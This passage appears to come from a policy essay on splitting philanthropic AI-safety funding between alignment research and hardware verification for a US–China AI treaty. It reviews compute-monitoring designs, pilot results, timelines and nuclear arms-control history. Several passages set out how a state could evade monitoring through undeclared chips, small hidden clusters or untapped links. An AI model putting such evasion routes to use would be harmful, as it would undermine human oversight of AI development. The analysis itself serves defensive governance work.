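A treaty could be such a technique. Suppose the best alignment methods have a 50% chance of failing. A second set of methods is just as reliable, but it also fails in nine out of ten cases where the first set fails. Adding it lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 45%. Adding instead a treaty that would prevent the disaster only 15% of the time, whether or not the alignment methods worked, would lower it to 42.5%, so the treaty is the better addition even though it is much less reliable.

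But treaties and alignment methods share some weaknesses. One of Dung and Mai's causes of failure is that people are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. If a country's companies won't adopt an expensive training method, its leaders may also refuse to sign a treaty that requires sacrifices. A sudden jump in AI abilities that leaves researchers too little time to respond could just as easily do the same to diplomats. In the example, the second set of alignment methods would be the better choice if the treaty's chance of working dropped from 15% to below 10% in the cases where alignment had failed.

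The call for "breadth-first" safety plans rests on the same arithmetic. In a depth-first plan, every step in a chain has to work. A breadth-first plan contains alternatives, such as one course of action that depends on condition A, another that would work if A were false, and a third in case the first two fail. If three independent alternatives each have a 40% chance of working, there is a 78% chance that at least one will.

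This is a reason for a funder to write down what the main plan assumes and pay for something that doesn't assume it. Alignment research for Greenblatt's Plans C and D assumes that a few months will be enough. Verification research assumes that governments will cooperate. Each can still help if the other's assumption fails. That doesn't justify funding every alternative, because each new one leaves less money for the rest, and three projects that get less than the minimum they need are worth less than one that gets enough.

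### Time and alignment

A treaty and alignment research are complements as well as substitutes, though the analysis so far has only considered that either might prevent a takeover. A delay does little good if alignment stalls, as in some of the AI Futures Project's exercises, and a good research programme may achieve little if it has only two months.

Total progress can be modeled as T × A, where T is the time available for safety work and A is the progress researchers make per unit of time. Suppose that T would be 4 and A would be 6 without the funder, who can add a total of 10 units to the two. The table compares this product with the sum T + A, which would be the right measure if T and A were perfect substitutes.

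| The funder's choice | T | A | T + A | T × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 on alignment | 4 | 16 | 20 | 64 |
| All 10 on verification | 14 | 6 | 20 | 84 |
| 5 on each | 9 | 11 | 20 | 99 |
| 6 on verification, 4 on alignment | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

If the two kinds of research are substitutes, the split makes no difference here, and any small cost advantage would justify spending everything on the cheaper one. If they are complements, splitting the money is clearly better, but the exact proportions matter little, since an even split does only 1% worse than the best one.

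The best split also depends on what others provide. Verification gets the larger share in this example because the world starts with less time (T) than alignment progress (A). If AI companies pay for a lot of alignment research anyway, A is already high, and a philanthropist does more good by adding to T.

Lifland estimates that there would be about one year for safety work in an all-out race and six under Plan A. If these were the only two possibilities and Plan A had a 10% chance, the expected time would be 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.5 years. Each extra percentage point for Plan A adds 0.05 years, or 3.3%. On the product model, making a deal one point more likely is therefore worth roughly as much as making alignment research 3.3% faster whether or not there is a deal. This overstates the deal's value if the sixth year of work is less useful than the first, and understates it if some problems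 cannot be solved in one year at any speed.

Cook and Corlouer divided spending between research and influence over how AI develops, which they treated as partial substitutes. Influence includes policy and personal contacts, so it is the closest thing in their model to work on a treaty. In each of their main scenarios, the best plan split the money roughly equally. When they assumed the two were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper on their assumptions. When they assumed the two were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly to build up influence, because the field had much less of it than research. The proportions depend on their guesses, but the pattern matches the one in the table.

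### When people disagree about what matters

Karnofsky's case for splitting starts from a different kind of uncertainty, about which worldview is right. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. One such belief is that chickens matter nearly as much as people, and another is that most of the good anyone can do lies in the distant future. Worldview diversification means that a foundation puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible.

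Part of the argument for splitting the money is that returns diminish. Suppose that, with a tenth of the budget each, one of ten worldviews would do 5 units of good and the other nine would do 1 unit each. An even split would then achieve 5 + 9 = 14 units. If, as Karnofsky guessed, ten times the money would only double the best worldview's output, giving it the whole budget would achieve 10. He accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

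Another part of the case for splitting the money is fairness. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to use their money before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone who ended up with far more than the rest would spend some of it on the others' causes. Karnofsky reckoned that the rich person's own causes would lose about half of what they could have had, while everyone else's would gain enormously. He also thought a foundation that backed only one long shot might never succeed, even with good judgement, and so could not learn from its record.

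Coefficient Giving's current *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and one that includes animals. It puts more emphasis on their lack of a common scale of value. Verification and alignment both seem to belong under catastrophic risk, so the policy helps determine how much money goes to AI safety rather than hen welfare or malaria, but gives little guidance on dividing the AI safety money.

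Disagreements within AI safety are mostly about facts, such as how hard alignment is, and both sides can measure success by the risk of takeover, so a funder can average their estimates. Suppose one camp thinks a takeover is likely and both kinds of work are valuable, with a = 6 for verification and b = 2 for alignment. A more optimistic camp thinks a = 0.4 and b = 1.6. With logarithmic returns, the first camp would give verification 75% of the money and the second 20%. If a funder gives each camp half the budget, 47.5% of the money will go to verification. If the funder instead thinks the camps are equally likely to be right and averages their numbers, a = 3.2 and b = 1.8, and verification will get 64%.

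The average favours the first camp because that camp believes more is at stake. This is correct if the goal is to reduce expected risk, but it also lets a camp gain influence by making larger claims. Dividing the budget prevents this, though it ignores real differences in the stakes. Dividing makes more sense when the disagreement is moral and the two sides' concerns can't be measured in a common unit, as between people who most fear extinction and people who most fear a permanent surveillance state.

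Some donors prefer to model even moral questions. Rethink Priorities runs a fund that pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its staff model moral weights, attitudes to risk and uncertainty about AI, then send the money where they think the next dollar will do the most good. Like Coefficient Giving's policy, the fund divides money between broad causes, but a similar model could be built for a single cause such as AI safety.

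### Looking at the whole field

These calculations apply to the field's total spending, so a single funder should rarely split its own money in the ideal proportions. Christiano made the same point about investing, arguing that donors who support a common cause should each choose investments that move their combined portfolio towards the right mix, even if their own portfolios end up lopsided.

Suppose other funders spend $855 million on alignment and $45 million on verification, and a new funder has $100 million to add. Returns are logarithmic, a/b is 1/4, and the ideal share for verification is again 20%, or $200 million of the combined total. If the new funder puts 20% of its money into verification and 80% into alignment, verification gets $65 million in all. If it gives everything to verification, verification gets $145 million, which is still below the ideal, and the new funder's money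 does about 60% more good than under the 20:80 split.

Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes how this could work without a plan. If everyone gives to the best charity, it eventually has all the money it can use, and the next donors move on to the second best. The money spreads out even though no donor splits a gift. But this works only if donors act in turn and can see what the others have done. If three newcomers saw the same gap and each gave $100 million to verification at the same time, it would have $345 million out of $1.2 billion, well above its ideal $240 million.

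Funders also react to each other's grants. If a large foundation cuts its own verification grants by a dollar for each dollar a newcomer gives, the newcomer has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved. A newcomer should therefore ask the foundation what it would fund with and without the newcomer's grants. If a project needs a minimum sum, several funders could each promise money on condition that the total reaches it, so that nobody pays for a project that can't be completed.

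Nobody publishes how the field's funding is split between verification and alignment, which makes it hard to choose proportions. If Coefficient Giving published its own split, smaller funders could see which area to favor. They would also need to count the AI companies' own alignment research, since a philanthropic budget that looks balanced may be a small part of a very unbalanced total.

Smaller funders should not rely entirely on the largest funder's estimates. If every funder uses the same figure for the chance of a treaty and that figure is wrong, the whole field makes the same mistake. Smaller funders can protect against this by making their own estimates, then taking everyone's grants into account when they decide where to give.

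### Where one researcher should work

Landsburg's argument applies even more strongly to a researcher's time than to a donor's money. One person is a small part of either field, and splitting a career between chip security and alignment usually produces less than spending it all on one. The two fields together need both kinds of specialist, but each specialist needs to consider the proportions only to see where help is scarce.

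Comparative advantage determines who should do which research. Suppose Ana could produce 10 units of alignment research a year or 5 of verification research, and Ben could produce 3 of alignment or 4 of verification. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2 units of alignment for each unit of verification she produces, while Ben gives up only three quarters of a unit. If each divides the year equally, together they produce 6.5 units of alignment and 4.5 of verification. If Ben works only on verification and Ana spends a tenth of her time on it, they produce 9 units of alignment and still 4.5 of verification.

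A researcher choosing between jobs can multiply how much they would produce in each by how much good the next unit of that work does. Suppose the next unit of verification work does five times as much good as the next unit of alignment work. An alignment researcher should then switch if they would be at least a fifth as productive after retraining. Many experienced researchers would take years to reach that level, and some never would. A student who could learn either subject gives up much less by choosing verification, so if verification is short of people, it should recruit first from students, and from chip engineers and diplomats who have never worked on AI safety.

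## Whether verification could be ready in time

Recruiting chip engineers to work on verification will help only if they can finish their devices before governments need them. How long the devices take to develop depends on what inspectors have to check. For example, a treaty might let companies use their declared chips to serve customers but not to train new models. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the hardware firm Amodo Design gives compliance with such a rule as an example of what companies should be able to prove.

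Training a model and serving it to customers use the same chips but leave different traces. Training keeps changing the model's weights, and thousands of chips have to send each other the changes, whereas the weights stay the same when the model answers customers. An inspector can therefore check whether the answers leaving a data centre come from an approved model, and whether the machines exchange more data than answering customers requires.

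### Checking one rule

Inspectors would start with a list of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would require chip factories to register so that both governments know where the chips are. Inspectors could compare the list with the serial numbers in each building and time the chips' replies to confirm their location. If everything matches, the declared chips are where they should be, but there may still be undeclared chips elsewhere.

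The inspectors would then record what goes in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design that puts network taps, which copy all the data passing through a cable, on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The taps turn the data into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different hash. The inspectors can later choose a few hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. Altered data wouldn't match its hash, and the company can't predict which records the inspectors will choose.

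Matching hashes prove that the company has kept a true record of the traffic, but not that an approved model produced that traffic. Data could also still leave through an untapped cable or radio link. Inspectors therefore also have to search the building and guard it against later changes.

Inspectors could check what the chips did by having a trusted machine repeat some of the work. The machine would load the approved model, read a customer's question from the record and compute the answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, proposes keeping this machine off every network so that it cannot leak the model or the conversation. If the new answer matches the recorded one, the approved model does give that answer to that question. But the inspectors have to trust the machine to run what the company declared, and the company has to trust it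 not to leak its secrets. MIRI's fallback, if the technique matures, is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the company prove that it had run the approved model without revealing the model or the text.

Comparing the two answers is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results to the same question. Chips round off numbers as they add them, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Engineers can force the chips to add in a fixed order, or they can accept any difference small enough to come from rounding. DiFR, a method Amodo is testing, takes the second approach. False records will pass if the tolerance is too loose, and inspectors will accuse honest companies if it is too tight.

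The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a share f of the records is false and they check n records at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If only one record in a million is false, the same check has a 0.3% chance. Inspectors can tolerate missing such a small fraction because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do roughly 10²⁷ operations a year, about the size of one very large training run. Work hidden behind 0.1% of its records would be about a thousandth of such a run. The calculation assumes that each record represents about the same amount of computing and that the inspectors recognise every false record they check.

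Even if every answer is genuine, the chips might do other work between answers and keep the results in memory. Inspectors could deal with this by having the company wipe the memory from time to time and prove that it has done so. Engineers have begun testing this method.

### Large data centres and small ones

The main assessments agree that governments could eventually check a rule like this in large, declared data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. They considered only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and described six largely independent ways of checking it:

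- security features built into the chips;
- network taps;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff; and
- national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think each of these could provide real evidence of compliance, but that a determined state could probably evade the three that rely on hardware until engineers make substantial progress. The three that rely on people could start sooner. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the government committing it.

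Harack and colleagues similarly conclude in the Oxford Martin report that governments could check rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about checking AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, which no military would want a rival to examine. Inspectors could, now or soon, check the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and serving, among other things, according to a United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

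MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, catalogues up to a hundred measures. It argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can walk through a building and unplug equipment have less need for chips with built-in verification features.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, sorts the measures in eight earlier proposals by purpose. Some stop the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules, some stop new chips from going missing, and some find chips already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could do the first two today. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, someone can cut its power. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced ones,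 three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the verdicts are not independent. Scher co-wrote one of these reports, and *How to Catch a GPU* takes its measures from the other reports. The verdicts also rest mostly on designs that nobody has tested against a hostile state. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, even though the system they consider sufficient gives inspectors continuous physical access to every monitored chip, at least at first.

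The assessments differ more on how much a government could check outside large data centres. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller projects, partly so that inspectors would not bother ordinary users. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computing power, because a small facility looks like any other building. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

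Research is even harder to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could enforce a ban on research that improves AI algorithms. He cites a study of two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

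Scher does not think the problem is hopeless. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field, few enough to monitor. A ban would also deter many of them. Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

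Most of the 28 measures Scher lists therefore concern people and organisations. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also station auditors inside AI companies, much as American inspectors have worked full time at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only the parts that broke the rules. Scher admits that some of these measures are not ready and that others may prove undesirable.

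Measures aimed at people will become less useful as AI takes over AI research. Anyone can copy an AI that does research, and a copy is harder to find than a person. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without raising the privacy objections that monitoring people would.

Small-scale research matters more the longer a treaty has to last. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year. A system that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of what satellites reliably detect, and about 400 in five. A treaty that covered only large data centres might therefore work well for a year or two and then fail, unless it also slowed research on algorithms.

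### What the pilots have found

Two organisations are testing parts of the system on real hardware. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, and a government-funded team will try to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and will publish the results, including failures, so Lucid cannot choose only the attacks its equipment survives.

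Amodo's most detailed published results are in *Memory Wipes*, which describes how an inspector could check that a computer has erased everything in its memory. The inspector sends a starting number, and the computer uses it to calculate a vast set of further numbers, which fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers stored in randomly chosen places and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply, which is enough time to look a number up but not to calculate it again. A computer that answers correctly must have filled its memory with the numbers, leaving almost no room for anything else.

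Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached drive. The engineers calculated that a simple version would take 61 hours to wipe 130 gigabytes on the H200 hardware. Splitting the memory into pieces and filling them at the same time was much faster. They estimated from those measurements that a wipe would take 43 minutes on one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

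That figure excludes the disks, which are far slower. When Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, the speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and the whole drive took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Amodo also had to correct its first published times, which left out part of the security requirement.

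A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of a data centre's working time, which a company might accept. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. Even the shorter wipe is too slow for some plans. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that nobody has time to copy a newly trained model out of it. Amodo's next tasks include writing to several disks at once and finding out whether data centres could keep their disks away from the chips.

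Other parts of the system are further behind. Amodo has graded the engineering work needed for a design based on rerunning samples, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports the grades. Work on the algorithms has progressed significantly, but Amodo judged four areas not on track: securing the machine that reruns the work, reporting the results, making sure taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Nobody had started trying to defeat the rerunning method.

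Even the taps raise basic questions. As Amodo explains in *Network Traffic Hashing*, engineers have to decide whether to hash whole data packets or only their contents. The choice affects how easily anyone can match the records to a rerun. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether manufacturers could produce enough taps that can handle the heavy traffic between AI chips. He recommends starting with a demonstration in a data centre that only serves customers.

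Lucid's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a simpler design that needs no rerunning. The design would divide a data centre into groups of chips just large enough to serve a model, and limit how much data each group could exchange with the outside. The limit might be 1 gigabit a second for a group of 72 chips, which is at least twice what the heaviest ordinary use requires but far too little for normal training. A router would also send customers' requests to groups at random, making it harder for the groups to work together. Inspectors would not have to see the model or any customer's text, and the equipment is already on the market.

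Lucid estimates that these limits would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model ten times the size of today's largest. An AI system produced the analysis behind that estimate, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. The design also enforces a weaker rule than the one in the example, because it does less to prevent training models of today's size or smaller. A limit on much larger models may still be worth having for a government that needs something within months. Companies would have to move other work, such as web searches by AI agents, out of the restricted groups.

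### Chips that nobody declares

Taps and reruns are useful only where inspectors know there are chips, so a government might comply in every declared data centre and train a model elsewhere. Plan A estimates that by the time the deal begins, China could have secretly diverted between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that Chinese officials start a year before the deal begins and do the job well, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

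A small share of the world's computing power could still be large. The authors' central estimate was the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. At 40% of peak speed, these could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for almost 20 training runs of 10²⁷ operations each. The authors think somebody would very probably discover a project of that size, but they are less sure of this than of their other estimates.

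Past smuggling shows how hard it is to count missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The export controls at the time were much weaker than the tracking in Plan A, but chips that went missing before a deal would already be off the list when inspectors arrived.

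Public records can show who owns many chips without showing where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, and intelligence agencies could certainly find more. They would still have to search for hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips with no known owner.

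Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, which gives a rough idea of what a secret project could achieve. A project with 1% of the world's computing power would work about a ninth as fast as the whole world would in a race, so in ten years it would make about 13 months' worth of the world's progress. With 0.1%, it would make between four and five months' worth. If AI was already close to automating its own research when the deal began, that difference might determine whether the project could produce something dangerous.

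The guess may not hold over so wide a range. Under Plan A, open publication would let the secret project copy everyone else's research, but the monitored world would keep adding chips, so the secret project's share of computing power would shrink. The authors think secret projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had automated programming, which is a reason to have the monitoring ready early.

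### Build time and time left

Estimates of how long the work will take depend on what has to be built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* allows about a year to put basic measures in place. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, gives one to two years for technology that would work without trust between the two sides. Harack and colleagues give a longer estimate of a "few years", and Longview Philanthropy expected a flexible device to take two to three years.

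The shorter estimates look optimistic for a complete system that could withstand a hostile state, because much of the work Amodo graded is not on track. They are more believable for a rough system built from existing parts. AI could help with the software, and perhaps with finding flaws in it, but factories would still have to make the equipment and technicians would have to install it in thousands of racks.

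Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research, the end of 2028, is only about two years away. The evidence he and Lifland use has mostly pointed to faster progress. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland's new estimate was 4.5 months. Over two years, task length would grow about 20-fold under Kokotajlo's old estimate and 64-fold under his new one.

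If better algorithms cause much of this progress, verification becomes harder because engineers have less time to build the tools and a secret project needs fewer chips.

The table shows the chance that a device started today would be finished before AI automates its own research. One column uses Kokotajlo's median of about two years, and the other a median of ten. Both assume that the chance of automation is the same every month until it happens.

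| Time needed to finish the device | Median of two years | Median of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 93% |
| 2 years | 50% | 87% |
| 3 years | 35% | 81% |
| 5 years | 18% | 71% |

A three-year device is more than twice as likely to be ready in time under the longer estimate as under the shorter one. A funder who accepts the shorter estimate should therefore value the same grant less, unless a deal could still work after automation begins. Governments might also want a deal well before automation, which would lower the chance of being ready in both columns.

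Working faster also helps more when time is short. Finishing a device in two years instead of three would raise its chance of being ready in time from 35% to 50% with a two-year median, but only from 81% to 87% with a ten-year median. A funder who expects automation by 2028 should pay for work that could be in use within about a year. This includes limits on network traffic, trained inspectors, and the physical security and audits that Amodo found to be behind schedule. Where possible, the funder should also pay teams to work in parallel, even if they duplicate some effort.

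Rough measures could also give engineers more time to finish better ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways to train under such restrictions, unless AI was greatly speeding up their research. If a deal began with rough measures that held for a year, a device that takes three years to build could be finished a year after the deal started and still be useful. If the median time until a deal is two years, the chance that the device is ready in time would rise from 35% to about 50%, the same gain as finishing it a year early.

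A funder who expects to have ten more years can support slower work, such as chips with security built in and repeated attempts to break each device. But by then, better algorithms could have made dangerous projects small enough to hide. Such a funder should therefore spend more on tracking new chips from the factory and on ways to detect forbidden research, and less on equipment that can only watch the largest data centres.

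## Whether research has brought rivals closer to agreement

A verification device finished on time is still useless if rivals never sign a treaty. Supporters of verification research often reply that the research makes rivals more likely to sign, and they cite the Cold War. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development". Harack and colleagues make the weaker claim that whether an agreement is feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Three nuclear cases and one biological case give some idea of how far either claim holds.

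### Seismology and the test ban

In the late 1950s, public alarm about radioactive fallout pressed governments to stop testing nuclear weapons. American officials doubted that they could detect underground Soviet tests, so President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to ask scientists. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. They concluded that 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ships could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, provided that inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year and negotiate a ban. Talks opened in October, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then went almost three years without a test.

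The speed of Eisenhower's offer is good evidence that scientists can help start a negotiation. But the experts removed an objection for people who already wanted to talk. Moscow had already announced a halt to its own tests in March, and the two leaders called the conference because they were considering a ban.

Further research made agreement harder. The experts had relied on data from a single contained underground explosion, a small American test in 1957. When the United States held more underground tests in October 1958, the signals were weaker than expected, so the proposed network would confuse many more earthquakes with bombs. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker still. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out.

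Washington responded with Project Vela, and the Pentagon spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The project equipped seismic stations in dozens of countries, and their records helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics, but it did not settle the dispute in time. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Inspectors could also spy. Better seismographs would have reduced the number of suspicious tremors, but leaders would still have had to decide how many to leave unexplained.

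In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty after less than two weeks of final talks in Moscow. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. Leaders probably wanted a treaty mostly because of fallout and the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Research mainly affected what the treaty covered, because governments banned the tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory.

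In 1976 an international group of seismologists began to plan a global monitoring network. Governments drew heavily on the group's work when they negotiated a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996. A funder who backed seismology in 1959 to help bring about a complete ban would have waited 37 years for a treaty text. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

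### Foreign instruments at the test sites

The next attempt began outside government in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Scientists from each country would place seismographs near the other's main test site. By July, Americans were recording tremors at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan. Their presence showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its soil, which American opponents of a test ban had long doubted.

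However, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped testing the year before and wanted a way to prove that he meant it, which the scientists gave him. They did not persuade the Reagan administration, which wanted to keep testing and did. When the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987, it made the American scientists switch off their instruments during the explosions.

The two governments then ran their own experiment to address a narrower problem. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had never ratified it, partly because officials suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit. Several American seismologists thought the officials were misreading the data. Shock waves travel better through the rock under the Soviet site than under Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American one of the same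 size.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They buried a cable close to the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a direct estimate of the bomb's power that they could compare with the distant seismic signal. In June 1990, the two governments signed new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

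Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. It is the best example of research that made a difference, because the treaty already existed and the main stated objection to it was technical. Politics still determined the timing. Seismologists had explained the error about the rock years earlier, but the White House agreed to a joint experiment only once relations with Gorbachev had improved. The gain was also modest, since a 150-kiloton limit allowed tests ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In terms of the long-shot formula, the political window was open and the experiment raised *q*, the chance that governments would make good use of it.

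### The ban on biological weapons

Governments can also reach an agreement without verification. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, largely because his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States could accept this because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and thought a cheat would gain little.

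The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing it, the country set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories that helped to expand a secret weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

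The 1972 treaty was signed despite its lack of verification, but other countries then had no reliable way to learn that it was failing. This matters for estimating the odds of an AI deal, because a forecaster who counts signatures would have scored the treaty as a success.

Later research did not lead to an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1990s a group of government experts assessed 21 possible verification measures, and diplomats negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes harder to resolve, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large group of AI chips is much easier to find than a fermenter, but it can also be used for both permitted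 and forbidden work.

### The nuclear laboratories and China

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began working with their Chinese counterparts. They discussed how to monitor a test ban and how to guard and count nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a protection system at an institute near Beijing.

China held its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The exchanges may have helped Chinese experts understand how the monitoring would work. But China would very probably have signed without them, because they were only about two years old, and China was under strong international pressure to stop testing and had just finished a series of tests it wanted.

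The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended because a committee of the US Congress, led by Christopher Cox, accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments later resumed some cooperation on nuclear security and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016. From a funder's point of view, the exchanges had some value even without a treaty, because everyone benefits when plutonium is well guarded. Their ending also shows that an accusation of spying can quickly stop this kind of work, whether or not the work was to blame.

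### Why nobody can read a success rate off these cases

A supporter could count the test ban, the 1988 experiment and China's signature in 1996 as successes, which makes three out of four, while a sceptic would count only the experiment. Even if they agreed on the count, four cases would be too few to tell much. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 80% with one success in four, and from about 20% to 99% with three. These cases are also famous, and historians have written much less about joint projects that led to nothing.

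The larger problem is that good relations encourage both research and treaties. In a hypothetical 20 periods of rivalry, relations are warm in ten. Governments sign a treaty in half of the warm periods and none of the cold ones, whether or not their scientists work together. Scientists work together in eight of the warm periods and two of the cold ones. On average, governments would sign a treaty in four of the ten periods with joint research and one of the ten without it. Research would seem to make a treaty four times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

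Research can also look less useful than it is if a study ends too soon. The seismologists who started planning a global network in 1976 had no results to show in the early 1980s, when relations were at their worst. Their work would have looked like a failure in a study of those years, but diplomats used it a decade later.

The cases suggest where to expect an effect. Research helped when leaders were already interested and a specific technical doubt stood in their way, but more research changed little when they disagreed about secrecy or the value of the weapons themselves. The AI diplomacy of 2026 may show which of these situations the United States and China are in.

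### How the official talks began

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI for years before their presidents did. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). They also compiled glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant by terms such as "frontier model".

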